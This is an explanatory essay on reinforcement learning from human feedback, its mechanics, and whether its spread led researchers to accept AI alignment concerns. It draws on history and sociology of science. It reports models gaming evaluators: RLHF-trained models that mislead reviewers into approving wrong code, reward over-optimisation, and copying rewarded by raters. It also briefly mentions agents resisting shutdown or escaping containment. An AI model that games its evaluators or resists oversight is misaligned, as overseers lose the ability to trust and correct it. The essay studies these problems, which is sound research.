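# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the acceptance of AI alignment concerns

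## The technique, the argument behind it and the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and further training shifts the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent papers from 2011. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI then applied it to language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people first encountered a model trained this way in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. RLHF is now one part of post-training,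 which is all the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training also includes newer methods, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers.

The researchers who adapted RLHF to language models had a motive beyond better products. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say they were motivated partly by a longer-term concern about AI systems whose behaviour departs from what people want. The question here is whether the technique's success led other machine-learning researchers to take that concern more seriously, or whether they adopted the technique without changing their view of the concern. The answer matters to anyone with an unpopular worry about a technology, who can either argue for it or build something useful in its spirit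 and hope that this earns the worry a hearing. RLHF is a favourable test of the second approach because the technique did spread. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe it as a default ingredient in the training of many language models.

### How RLHF works

After its first stage of training, a language model does little more than continue text. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model at this stage was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with post-training named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

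The standard method for getting from the first behaviour to the second has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that later developers copied in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and a team of about 40 contractors. In the first step, the contractors wrote example answers and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

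The second step replaces writing with judging. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs in which one answer beats another. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The rewards of two answers, r_a and r_b, translate into a prediction about a human rater:

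P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives one half. If answer a has a reward of 2.1 and answer b a reward of 1.0, the gap is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is about 0.75, so the model predicts a 75% chance that the rater prefers a. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is about 0.29 if she preferred a and about 1.39 if she preferred b. Lowering the total loss over many thousands of pairs raises the rewards of preferred answers relative to the others. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, adding five to every reward would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by hand, at the average reward of the contractors' own example answers.

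A reward predicts what somebody would prefer, and people differ. The labellers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

In the third step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

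expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model from the first step. The expected reward is the average score of the answers that the model now gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its answers have moved from those of the starting model: it is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. If training has made some answer ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β set at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 of its reward. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward, as Lambert explains.

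Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. Without the penalty, training can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. This can happen because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it is fitted to the judgements of raters who may themselves be wrong. The argument for worrying about more capable systems starts from these limitations.

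### The argument in four claims

That argument is usually told as one story. It consists of four propositions, and a person can stop after any of them.

1. Goals are hard to specify, so AI systems should learn them from human judgement.
2. Learning from human judgement fails once systems outrun people's ability to evaluate their work.
3. Such a failure in very capable AI could be catastrophic.
4. Work on the problem should have priority now.

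Nearly everyone in machine learning accepts claim 1, because the failures it describes are familiar. Accepting it doesn't require an opinion about the future of AI. In one much-cited example, a program trained to win points in a boat-racing game went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. In summarisation, researchers scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, and a model trained to maximise that score produced barely readable summaries. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what reward one could write down for a household robot, and Lambert says that RLHF arose mainly as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify.

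Claim 2 does, and comparing two jobs for the same rater shows why. In the first, which Stiennon and colleagues set their labellers, she reads a Reddit post and compares two summaries of it, each a few dozen words long. If a summary invents a fact, she can catch the error by checking the post. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

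In the second job she reviews a codebase of several thousand lines that the model wrote. It works when she runs it, but a check on file access has a hole that an attacker could use. She does not find the hole in the time she has, so she marks the work as good. Her approval becomes training data. The reward model then scores this kind of code a little higher, and the next round of training makes it a little more common. Each of the three steps has run correctly, with the same formulas as before, but her preference no longer tracks the quality of the work.

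There is evidence that this happens well short of superhuman AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers spent around fifty minutes on each piece and still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models did. Some reviewers did not know the relevant software libraries, and the bugs were unusually hard because they had to be ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program a model wrote. After the model was trained with RLHF on programming problems, evaluators approved its work 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more often correct, and their rate of wrong verdicts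 rose from 31% to 46%. The reward was whether a program passed two easy tests, which the researchers used to imitate a hurried human check, so the result is more about weak evaluation than about RLHF with careful raters. But claim 2 predicts that people will be left with weak evaluation.

A researcher can know all this, use RLHF every day and still reject the rest of the argument. She may reject claim 2 because people have always used tests, specialists and instruments to check what they cannot judge by eye. McAleese and colleagues give her some support, since reviewers in their study wrote more thorough critiques when an AI critic helped them. Researchers call methods of this kind scalable oversight. Or she may grant that raters will fall behind but reject claim 3, because she expects a hidden flaw in a codebase to lead to a breach, a patch and perhaps a lawsuit, and does not see how that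 would lead to catastrophe. Or she may grant that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe but reject claim 4, because she thinks such systems are decades away or that present harms deserve her time more. In each case she fully accepts claim 1, so her use of RLHF is consistent with her views.

Success with the summaries does not settle the point she raised, because the rater could check the work on that task, and claim 2 is that this will stop being possible. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their own project improved current models and so did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they defended it as a building block for methods that might. A reader who noticed only how well the models behaved could conclude instead that getting AI to do what people want is turning out to be easier than the worriers had feared.

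### What there is to accept

Talk of the field "accepting alignment" runs together four things: a tool, a word, a problem and its urgency.

The technique is the three-step procedure, and people can use it without taking a view about advanced AI. Dung and Mai distinguish its safety rationale, that rewarding harmless answers makes them more likely, from its effect on usability, that an erratic text-predictor starts to follow instructions. A company can want the technique for its usability alone. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar distinction in a footnote. They observed that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to improve performance on their own use case, which is a different purpose from advancing the alignment of general-purpose systems.

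"Alignment" originally meant getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, including in situations where nobody can check. The term now covers almost any training on preferences. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the process of fitting a model's outputs to human expectations and treats it as a routine stage of development. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) argues that the term had become a rhetorical placeholder that everyone could agree with in principle but that had no shared definition to put into practice. A rise in the number of papers with "alignment" in the title therefore shows that the word is used more often, but it is weak evidence of anything else.

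Claims 2 and 3 describe the problem, and claim 4 is that it is urgent. These are beliefs, which are harder to observe than a training run or a title. One can look for them in the reasons researchers give for their work, in their answers to direct questions, and in what they work on when they have a choice.

### Two views and what each predicts

The acceptance view is that RLHF's success made machine-learning researchers more willing to accept claims 2 to 4. The decoupling view is that they adopted RLHF, and perhaps accepted claim 1, without accepting claims 2 to 4. We would expect different evidence under each view.

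| Kind of evidence | Acceptance view | Decoupling view |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers who took up RLHF for ordinary purposes begin to discuss failures beyond human evaluation, and to give them as a reason for their own work | Papers justify RLHF by helpfulness, style or test scores; "alignment" appears in its broad sense; the founders' reasons shrink to a citation or vanish |
| Surveys | Concern about advanced AI rises as RLHF spreads, and rises more among researchers who work with it than among similar researchers who do not | Concern stays level, or rises just as much among researchers with no connection to RLHF |
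| Personal accounts | Researchers who changed their minds name RLHF, or the ways in which it fails, among their reasons | They name other causes, such as a jump in what models can do; heavy users of RLHF report no change of mind |

Both views could be right about different people. A few hundred researchers may have come to the alignment problem through RLHF, while many thousands used the technique without ever thinking about alignment.

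Some of these predictions are also easier to test than others. Papers are plentiful, but researchers write them to get past reviewers, so leaving out a paragraph about catastrophe may reflect convention more than disbelief. Self-selection complicates comparisons between researchers who work with RLHF and those who do not, because people who were already worried had a reason to choose that work. The worst difficulty is timing, because ChatGPT made RLHF famous and also showed many researchers at once how capable language models had become. If concern rose after 2022, RLHF may have raised it, or seeing what the models could do may have, and researchers could not separate the two effects with a survey that measured only how worried respondents were.

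## Theory: how a technique can spread with or without its founders' reasons

The acceptance view needs a mechanism by which RLHF's success on present chatbots changed people's beliefs about future systems, and the decoupling view needs one by which thousands of people could use the method without taking in the argument that came with it. Sociologists and historians of science have described both kinds of process, mostly in studies of biologists and physicists.

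### How success could carry the belief

In the mid-1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute, recording what the biologists did and how they explained it. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) distinguishes two kinds of credit that scientists seek, which are reward, or recognition for past work, such as a prize, and credibility, the standing that lets a scientist do future work because others believe, fund and hire her. Scientists constantly convert credibility from one form to another. They use money to buy equipment, equipment to produce data, data to write papers, and papers to build the reputation that attracts more money.

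One of their cases is a researcher called Dietrich, who spent years purifying an enzyme. Judged by reward, his career was a failure, because after ten years he had no awards and fewer than eight citations a year. But the enzyme work had shown that he could work independently, and that credibility got him a fellowship at the institute, where he moved into peptide research, a much more active field. He was soon receiving offers of laboratory space and technicians in Germany.

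The acceptance view needs a conversion of this kind, from skill at training models to a hearing for claims 2 to 4. Latour and Woolgar observed a habit that would help, which was that the scientists hardly separated a claim from the person who made it. One researcher was about to inject a rat with a peptide that a colleague had reported to be unusually active. He bet that it would do nothing, because he had seen the colleague's records and distrusted them. Latour and Woolgar wrote that "the credibility of the proposal and of the proposer are identical". Someone impressed by the people who made language models usable might likewise take their warnings more seriously.

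The test on the rat, however, settled the matter within minutes. Nobody can test claim 3 that way, so a listener would have to take it on trust for much longer, without knowing when it would be settled. Dietrich's credibility also brought him mainly money, staff and a position. The developers of RLHF could gain all of those without persuading any colleague that advanced AI is dangerous.

Belief could also spread through personal contact. A product engineer who works beside a colleague worried about claim 2 may hear the argument from someone whose code she already trusts. How often this happens depends on how the worried colleague behaves. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, list four ways people manage the strain of belonging to two social worlds: they pass as ordinary members of one, deny the other, move back and forth, or form a new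 world with others like themselves. Only those who move back and forth would reliably bring arguments from one world to the other. A safety-minded engineer who passes as an ordinary one keeps quiet about her worries, and one who leaves to join a like-minded group no longer works beside the engineers she might have persuaded.

A newcomer might instead learn the tool first and the reasons later. Suppose a graduate student takes up RLHF because that is where the jobs are. She runs into over-optimisation in her own work, looks for an explanation, and finds that some of what she reads treats it as an early case of a larger problem. She learns more from the technique's failure than from its success. But people who come for opportunities may never care about anything else. One of Latour and Woolgar's scientists described a field that people flooded into after a striking experiment. Some published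 pure speculation, and many left when negative results accumulated. A student who cared only about opportunities would treat over-optimisation as a bug to fix before the next release, and she might approach mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, in the same way.

### How the belief gets left behind

Star and Griesemer developed their theory by studying a museum whose contributors wanted different things. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She wanted a record of Californian wildlife before it disappeared. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to extend Darwin's theory by explaining how changes in the environment drive natural selection. He needed many specimens, with exact notes on where and when each animal was caught. Amateur collectors supplied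 specimens because they enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation. Trappers did it for money, and Alexander complained that ordinary trappers saw only commercial value in a skin.

Grinnell taught these people a procedure without trying to convert them to his theory. They learned how to preserve and label an animal, and what to write about its habitat in a notebook of standard format. Star and Griesemer argue that methods spread further than theories because they specify "how, and not what or why". A collector could follow the rules without knowing any evolutionary biology, and differences of belief about evolution seldom interfered with the work.

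RLHF spread as a procedure that people could use without sharing its founders' reasons. An alignment researcher and a company with a customer-service chatbot can both show a rater two answers and record which one the rater prefers, and neither needs to know why the other does it.

Star and Griesemer call what such groups share boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Maps of California served this purpose at the museum. The collectors' maps emphasised campsites and trails, while the biologists filled the same outline with shaded ecological zones. A reward model could do the same inside an AI company. A product team can use it to measure what customers like, while an alignment researcher sees it as an imperfect substitute for what people intend and is interested in how it fails. Both want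 it to be more accurate, so they can improve it together for years without agreeing on what it is for.

Star later warned that people who borrowed the concept had concentrated on this flexibility of meaning and neglected, among other things, the working arrangements that the groups share. This limits how far the concept applies to RLHF. A reward model may well be a boundary object inside a company where safety researchers and product engineers train the same models. A start-up that downloads the code has no safety researchers to cooperate with, so RLHF is only a tool for its engineers.

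Grinnell's methods brought him collections, a patron's money and the freedom to pursue his theory, although Alexander had little interest in the theory itself. Safety-minded researchers could likewise have gained budgets and senior posts from RLHF without anyone around them accepting claims 2 to 4. Their professional success is therefore weak evidence for the acceptance view.

In *Trading Zone*, Galison argues that twentieth-century physics worked in a similar way. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers had their own journals and conferences. Theorists and experimenters often disagreed about what entities existed, yet the groups coordinated their work. Galison compares them to peoples who trade with each other while attaching "utterly different significance" to the goods. Trading partners often develop a contact language, which can be a single-purpose jargon, a somewhat broader pidgin,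 or a creole, which is rich enough for poetry and for discussing language itself.

The jargon of RLHF includes "reward", "KL" and "win rate", the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answers to another's. Engineers can use these terms to plan a training run, but not easily to state claim 2. When the reviewer missed the security hole, her approval would have raised both the reward and the win rate. Describing what went wrong requires a term for the quality she failed to see, which nobody on the project is measuring.

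Galison's comparison may exaggerate the distance between the groups, though. Safety-minded researchers and their colleagues learned the same mathematics and read many of the same papers, so they could have discussed claim 2 in ordinary English. Where they did not, a lack of interest explains this better than a lack of vocabulary.

Adopters also change what they adopt. Researchers who study how innovations spread call this re-invention, and they expect more of it when the innovation is a general tool, when its parts are independent, when adopters have many different problems to solve, and when they have little contact with its promoters. These conditions fit RLHF fairly well once it had left the laboratories that developed it. The founders' reasons are also the easiest part to remove. The training procedure in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues would work the same without any of the sentences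 about superhuman systems. Removing the reasons may even have helped the technique last. In American public schools in the 1970s, teachers and administrators were more likely to keep an innovation if they had reworked it to suit themselves.

### What success should do to a belief

These mechanisms describe what people tend to do, but not what they should conclude from RLHF's success. A reasonable person could reach opposite conclusions by two routes. For example, a machine-learning researcher might have given claim 2 a probability of 20% before RLHF succeeded on chatbots. The numbers here are invented to show the logic.

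The direct route is to treat the success as evidence about claim 2. People can judge most of a chatbot's answers, so RLHF was likely to work there whether or not claim 2 is true. Suppose she puts the probability of success at 0.95 if claim 2 is false and at 0.90 if it is true, slightly lower because even some chatbot answers are hard to check. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 0.19

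Her belief falls from 20% to about 19%. The fall is small because the success was almost equally likely either way.

The credibility route is to treat the success as evidence about the founders. Suppose it raises her belief that they are competent from 50% to 75%, which would follow if success was three times as likely with competent founders as with incompetent ones. Suppose also that she would believe claim 2 at 30% if they are competent and at 10% if they are not. Then

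before: 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.20

after: 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25

Her belief rises from 20% to 25%. To combine the routes, start from the new odds of 25 to 75 and multiply the two sides by 0.90 and 0.95, which gives 22.5 to 71.25, or 24%. (This assumes that claim 2 affects the chance of success by the same factor whether or not the founders are competent.) The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

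| What she assumes | Belief in claim 2 after the success |
|---|---|
| Direct route only | 19% |
| Credibility route only | 25% |
| Both routes | 24% |
| Both, but success had only a 0.50 chance if claim 2 is true | 15% |
| Both, but the founders' competence tells her nothing about claim 2 | 19% |

With these figures for competence, the success raises her belief overall if it was at least three-quarters as likely with claim 2 true as with claim 2 false. This requires her to think that claim 2 is mainly about work that people cannot yet check. If she thinks there would already have been serious trouble with chatbots if claim 2 were true, the success is strong evidence against it.

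A sceptic may also doubt that the founders' competence bears on claim 2, because building a good training method takes engineering skill and claim 2 is a forecast. Christiano had his own reasons for expecting practical success to help, but she would want to know what the founders had predicted. If they had said in advance that RLHF would work where people can judge the output and fail where they cannot, its success would confirm the first half of that forecast and give her some reason to trust the second.

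The credibility route also requires an adopter to know who the founders were and what they believed. An engineer who learns RLHF from a software library, unaware that its developers had any worries, has no one to credit. She can still update directly on the technique's success, which slightly lowers her belief in the founders' concerns. So the more adopters separate the technique from its origins, the less its success can support the founders' argument.

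A bigger fall is possible if she does not separate the four claims. Suppose she has a single belief, that getting AI to do what people want is very hard, and gives it a 50% probability. If she thinks RLHF had a 30% chance of working on chatbots if this belief is true and a 90% chance if it is false, its success lowers that probability to 25%. She would then think RLHF has largely solved the problem. The broad sense of "alignment" makes it easy to mistake the four claims for one, because a well-behaved chatbot counts as aligned in that sense. Even a researcher who keeps the claims separate, and whose belief in claim 2 has risen, could become less convinced of claim 4 if she concludes that companies now have the money and motive to deal with the problem themselves.

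### A precedent: correlation and regression

Statisticians have long used two techniques whose founders had a purpose that most users no longer share. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, grew sweet peas and found that the offspring of unusually large or small seeds were, on average, closer to the ordinary size than their parents had been. He called this reversion, and later regression. In its modern form a regression line is

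predicted y − average y = b × (x − average x)

where x might be the height of a child's parents, y the height of the child, and b the slope of the line. If b is two-thirds, parents who are three inches taller than average will have children who are, on average, two inches taller than average. Correlation expresses how closely two quantities go together on a scale from −1 to 1, whatever their units, so that one can compare the inheritance of height with the inheritance of, say, musical ability.

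Galton believed that ability ran in families, and he promoted eugenics, the programme of improving a population by influencing who has children. Slopes were useful to him because they measured how much of the parents' advantage the children would keep. Karl Pearson, a much stronger mathematician, developed the methods further and took over the Eugenics Laboratory that Galton had created.

How much eugenics contributed to the mathematics is disputed. Edwards opens *Hereditary Genius*, his review of MacKenzie's *Statistics in Britain 1865-1930* (1981), by asking whether biometry, the statistical study of living things, and hence much of modern statistics, grew out of the eugenics movement. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* presents evidence that Pearson kept his biometric and eugenic work apart, with separate financial accounts, journals and methods, and that he took on the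 Eugenics Laboratory reluctantly, mainly as a favour to Galton. If that is right, Pearson himself had begun to separate the technique from the motive before most users had heard of either.

Later users could learn the methods without supporting eugenics. Yule's *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, a general textbook by one of Pearson's former students, was in its eighth edition by 1927. In *How statistical is eugenics?*, Mao (2026) recalls that he long thought of regression and correlation as abstractions that had emerged from the internal logic of probability theory. Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* reports that universities and scientific associations have removed the names of Galton, Pearson and Ronald Fisher, another founder of modern statistics, from buildings and prizes. Statisticians still use the methods every day.

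*The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that the break with eugenics was not clean and that remnants of its influence survive in the idea of correlation itself. Whether or not this is true of correlation, a technique can preserve some of its makers' concerns among people who have never heard of those makers. For example, anyone who trains a model with the KL penalty is guarding against over-optimisation, whatever they think about advanced AI.

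The comparison with RLHF is about how methods spread, and the motives behind them are not morally alike. Galton ranked races by supposed intellect, and eugenicists wanted to decide who should have children. The researchers who adapted RLHF to language models wanted to prevent AI systems from acting against people's wishes. In both cases, the method works equally well for someone who knows nothing of the motive. An economist can fit a regression line to prices without any opinion about heredity, just as a company can train a polite chatbot without any opinion about superhuman AI.

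The parallel is weaker in other respects. Eugenics was a respectable reform movement when Galton and Pearson were working, so their case is little evidence of whether a useful technique can get people to take an unpopular worry seriously. Unlike concern about AI, eugenics later fell into disgrace, for reasons that had nothing to do with statistics, above all the crimes of Nazi Germany. Statisticians who knew the history then had good reason to leave it out.

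The most important difference between regression and RLHF is how the founders' motive relates to the tool. An agronomist who uses regression to study wheat yields will never find an argument for eugenics in her results. Claim 2, however, is a prediction about where RLHF stops working. If it is correct, people who have never read the founders will encounter the problem when they train models on tasks that raters cannot judge, much as the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues approved incorrect programs. Some of them may then arrive at the founders' reasons on their own.

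## What the founders said they were doing, 2015 to 2021

We need to know what the founders' reasons were, and where they stated them, to tell whether later users of RLHF kept those reasons. The main technical papers all connect the method with safety, but none makes the whole four-claim argument. Christiano made the rest of it in blog posts and interviews.

### Learning from feedback before the safety argument

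Years earlier, researchers with no evident interest in superhuman AI were training machines on human judgements. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced one such system, TAMER, in 2009. A person watches a learning program, or agent, and rewards its individual actions. The agent learns to predict this feedback and takes the action it predicts will be rated highest. A later system, COACH, treats the feedback as showing whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that a person could use either system to teach a backflip without being able to do one. But the trainer has to think ahead, because the agent considers only the next step.

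Other researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores. Riad Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole runs of an agent's behaviour, and by 2013 there was enough work of this kind for Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz to write a preliminary survey. The formula that turns two rewards into a predicted preference comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The Elo system for rating chess players works on a similar principle.

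Patrick Pilarski and colleagues had a person train the controller of a powered artificial limb, and Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues used preference learning to control a dialogue system. These applications were practical, and Claim 1 was enough reason to work on them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, and that their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Akrour's simulated systems had only a few moving parts, and their rewards were weighted sums of hand-picked features. The safety motive therefore came from the people who scaled the method up, and an engineer who now uses RLHF only to improve a product is doing much the same as the people who first developed it.

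### From approval to backflips

Christiano came to the method from a different direction. Around 2015 he was writing blog posts about machines that pursue goals of their own. If such machines became as clever as people, he argued, their goals might shape the future as much as ours do. He proposed agents that would act on their operator's approval instead. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he described an agent that picks the action a with the highest value of

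V(a) = how good the operator would consider a to be, upon reflection

When booking travel, such an agent would choose each step by how its user would rate that step after thinking about it, rather than pursue the lowest fare by whatever means worked.

In *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano listed question answering and sequence prediction as natural starting points for building this, and added that the idea might even be possible with reinforcement learners. In another post, he assumed a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm and asked whether schemes for controlling it would keep working as systems improved. He wanted systems to become more helpful as they became more capable, and he called any departure from that a failure of scalability. This is close to claim 2, and he wrote it before the experiments that made RLHF practical.

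By 2017 he was at OpenAI, working on a simpler version with colleagues there and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games while hiding the score from them. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. The reward model and the agent trained at the same time.

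On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agents improved at most of them, but with human feedback they never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the true score did with a comparable algorithm, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, a task that had no built-in score, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

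Christiano and colleagues reported that their experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For a typical Atari run, they estimated that the labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing about $25. They concluded that further reducing the amount of human feedback would bring diminishing returns.

They gave two reasons for the work. The first was that many tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, have goals that are hard to write down, and solving this problem would let machine learning be used for more tasks. The second was that the same difficulty underlies concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. For these concerns they cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on whether to fear supersmart robots, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,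 a 2016 paper that Christiano had co-written. So they argued for claim 1 directly, but readers would find claim 3 only in the works they cited.

They did not make claim 2. They recommended the method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and did not discuss tasks where people can't recognise it either. Their treatment of human error shows how far they were from that problem. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. If the basic formula gives a probability p that she prefers one clip, the corrected prediction is

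0.9p + 0.05

which never exceeds 95%, however much better the clip is. The allowance is the same for easy and hard comparisons. Under claim 2, errors become more common as the work gets harder, and they favour work that looks good, so a fixed allowance for random slips would not correct them. In his earlier formula Christiano had specified what the operator would think "upon reflection". The contractors had a few seconds.

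The researchers did find one failure that resembles the larger worry. When they collected all the feedback at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. To remedy this, the researchers kept collecting feedback as the agent changed.

### When people cannot judge the result

A year later, Leike and colleagues stated claim 2 outright, using "alignment" in its original sense. Their general form of the 2017 method assumed that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. But they listed results that people find difficult to judge directly, including machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein and the delayed effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. They wrote that reward modelling by unaided humans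 cannot solve tasks with such results.

In 2018, before RLHF had produced good summaries or a popular chatbot, the founders predicted both where it should work and where it should stop working. This matters to a sceptic deciding how much the method's later success should count in the founders' favour. The prediction about where it should work has held up well, but they gave no date or level of capability at which it should stop working, so that part would be hard to prove wrong.

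They proposed recursive reward modelling as a remedy. Suppose we want to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading each draft in full would take a person far too long, so we first train simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. A person can judge that work. She then judges the novels with those agents' help, and her verdicts are used to train the agent that writes them. In principle, we can repeat this step, using the agents from each round to help a person evaluate the agents in the next.

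If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent makes it possible to train an aligned successor, then every agent in the chain is aligned. This argument has the form of a proof by induction, and it fails if small errors grow from one round to the next. Leike and colleagues called the accumulation of errors an important open question. They also described their proposal as a research direction, not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

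They were more reserved on claim 3. Their list of problems includes agents that prevent people from switching them off and agents that escape containment, but their examples of unacceptable outcomes were an email that an assistant should never send, a robot that injures someone and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. They closed by saying that alignment research could get ahead of future bottlenecks to deploying machine learning, a version of claim 4 that a company could accept without believing in catastrophe.

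The founders also wanted a low alignment tax, meaning that aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than other agents. Otherwise, people would have an incentive to build unaligned ones. This requirement is sensible if the aim is for everyone to use the method, but companies can also adopt a method that meets it for their own reasons, so the founders' strategy made decoupling easier from the beginning.

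### The move to language

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. They gave separate reasons why the work was important for capability and for safety. On capability, they said that imitating human text does not teach a model to correct mistakes in its own writing, and that training on automatic metrics can make the text worse.

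The researchers' safety reason for training on language was that they saw it as a step towards three methods that did not yet work in general: recursive reward modelling; amplification, in which a person supervises an AI with help from copies of it; and debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They presented it this way because all three methods require people and machines to communicate about complicated matters. Claim 2 is the reason anyone would want such methods, but a reader who did not already know the proposals could miss it.

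The results included a small example of what the founders were worried about. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to make text more cheerful or more descriptive. For summaries the researchers collected 60,000, and the model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time with Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

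Ziegler and colleagues did not believe the summaries were that good. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected some raters were using copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The raters' approval did not match the quality the researchers wanted, even though an attentive person can judge this task. The researchers blamed the quality of their data and planned to collect it differently. Most engineers would see this as a labelling problem, though it might look like an early warning to someone already thinking about claim 2.

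Stiennon and colleagues fixed the labelling problem by giving their raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room where they could ask questions. They then trained a model on the resulting comparisons. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. This was a good commercial argument for RLHF, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

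The same paper contains the clearest safety argument in the three RLHF papers that Christiano co-wrote. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that as systems become more capable, their mistakes might become harder to spot and the consequences more severe. They were particularly interested in extending human feedback to tasks that people can't easily evaluate. They did not warn of catastrophe, and their version of claim 4 was that this was an important area for further research.

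Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, continued the work in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The title presents an assistant as a place to study alignment, whereas a product team would more naturally treat alignment as a way to improve an assistant. But the title does not commit anyone to claim 3 or claim 4. The paper cites both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work on getting language models to write programs and solve mathematics problems, so safety and capability research were still closely connected.

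### What the papers left to interviews

The first four papers differ most from Christiano's interviews on claims 3 and 4.

| Text | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Argued | Absent | By citation | Absent |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Argued | Argued | Hinted at | Argued from deployment |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Argued | Implied | Absent | Absent |
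| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Argued | Stated | Mild form | Mild form |
| Christiano's interviews, 2018 and 2021 | Stated | Stated | Argued at length | Argued |

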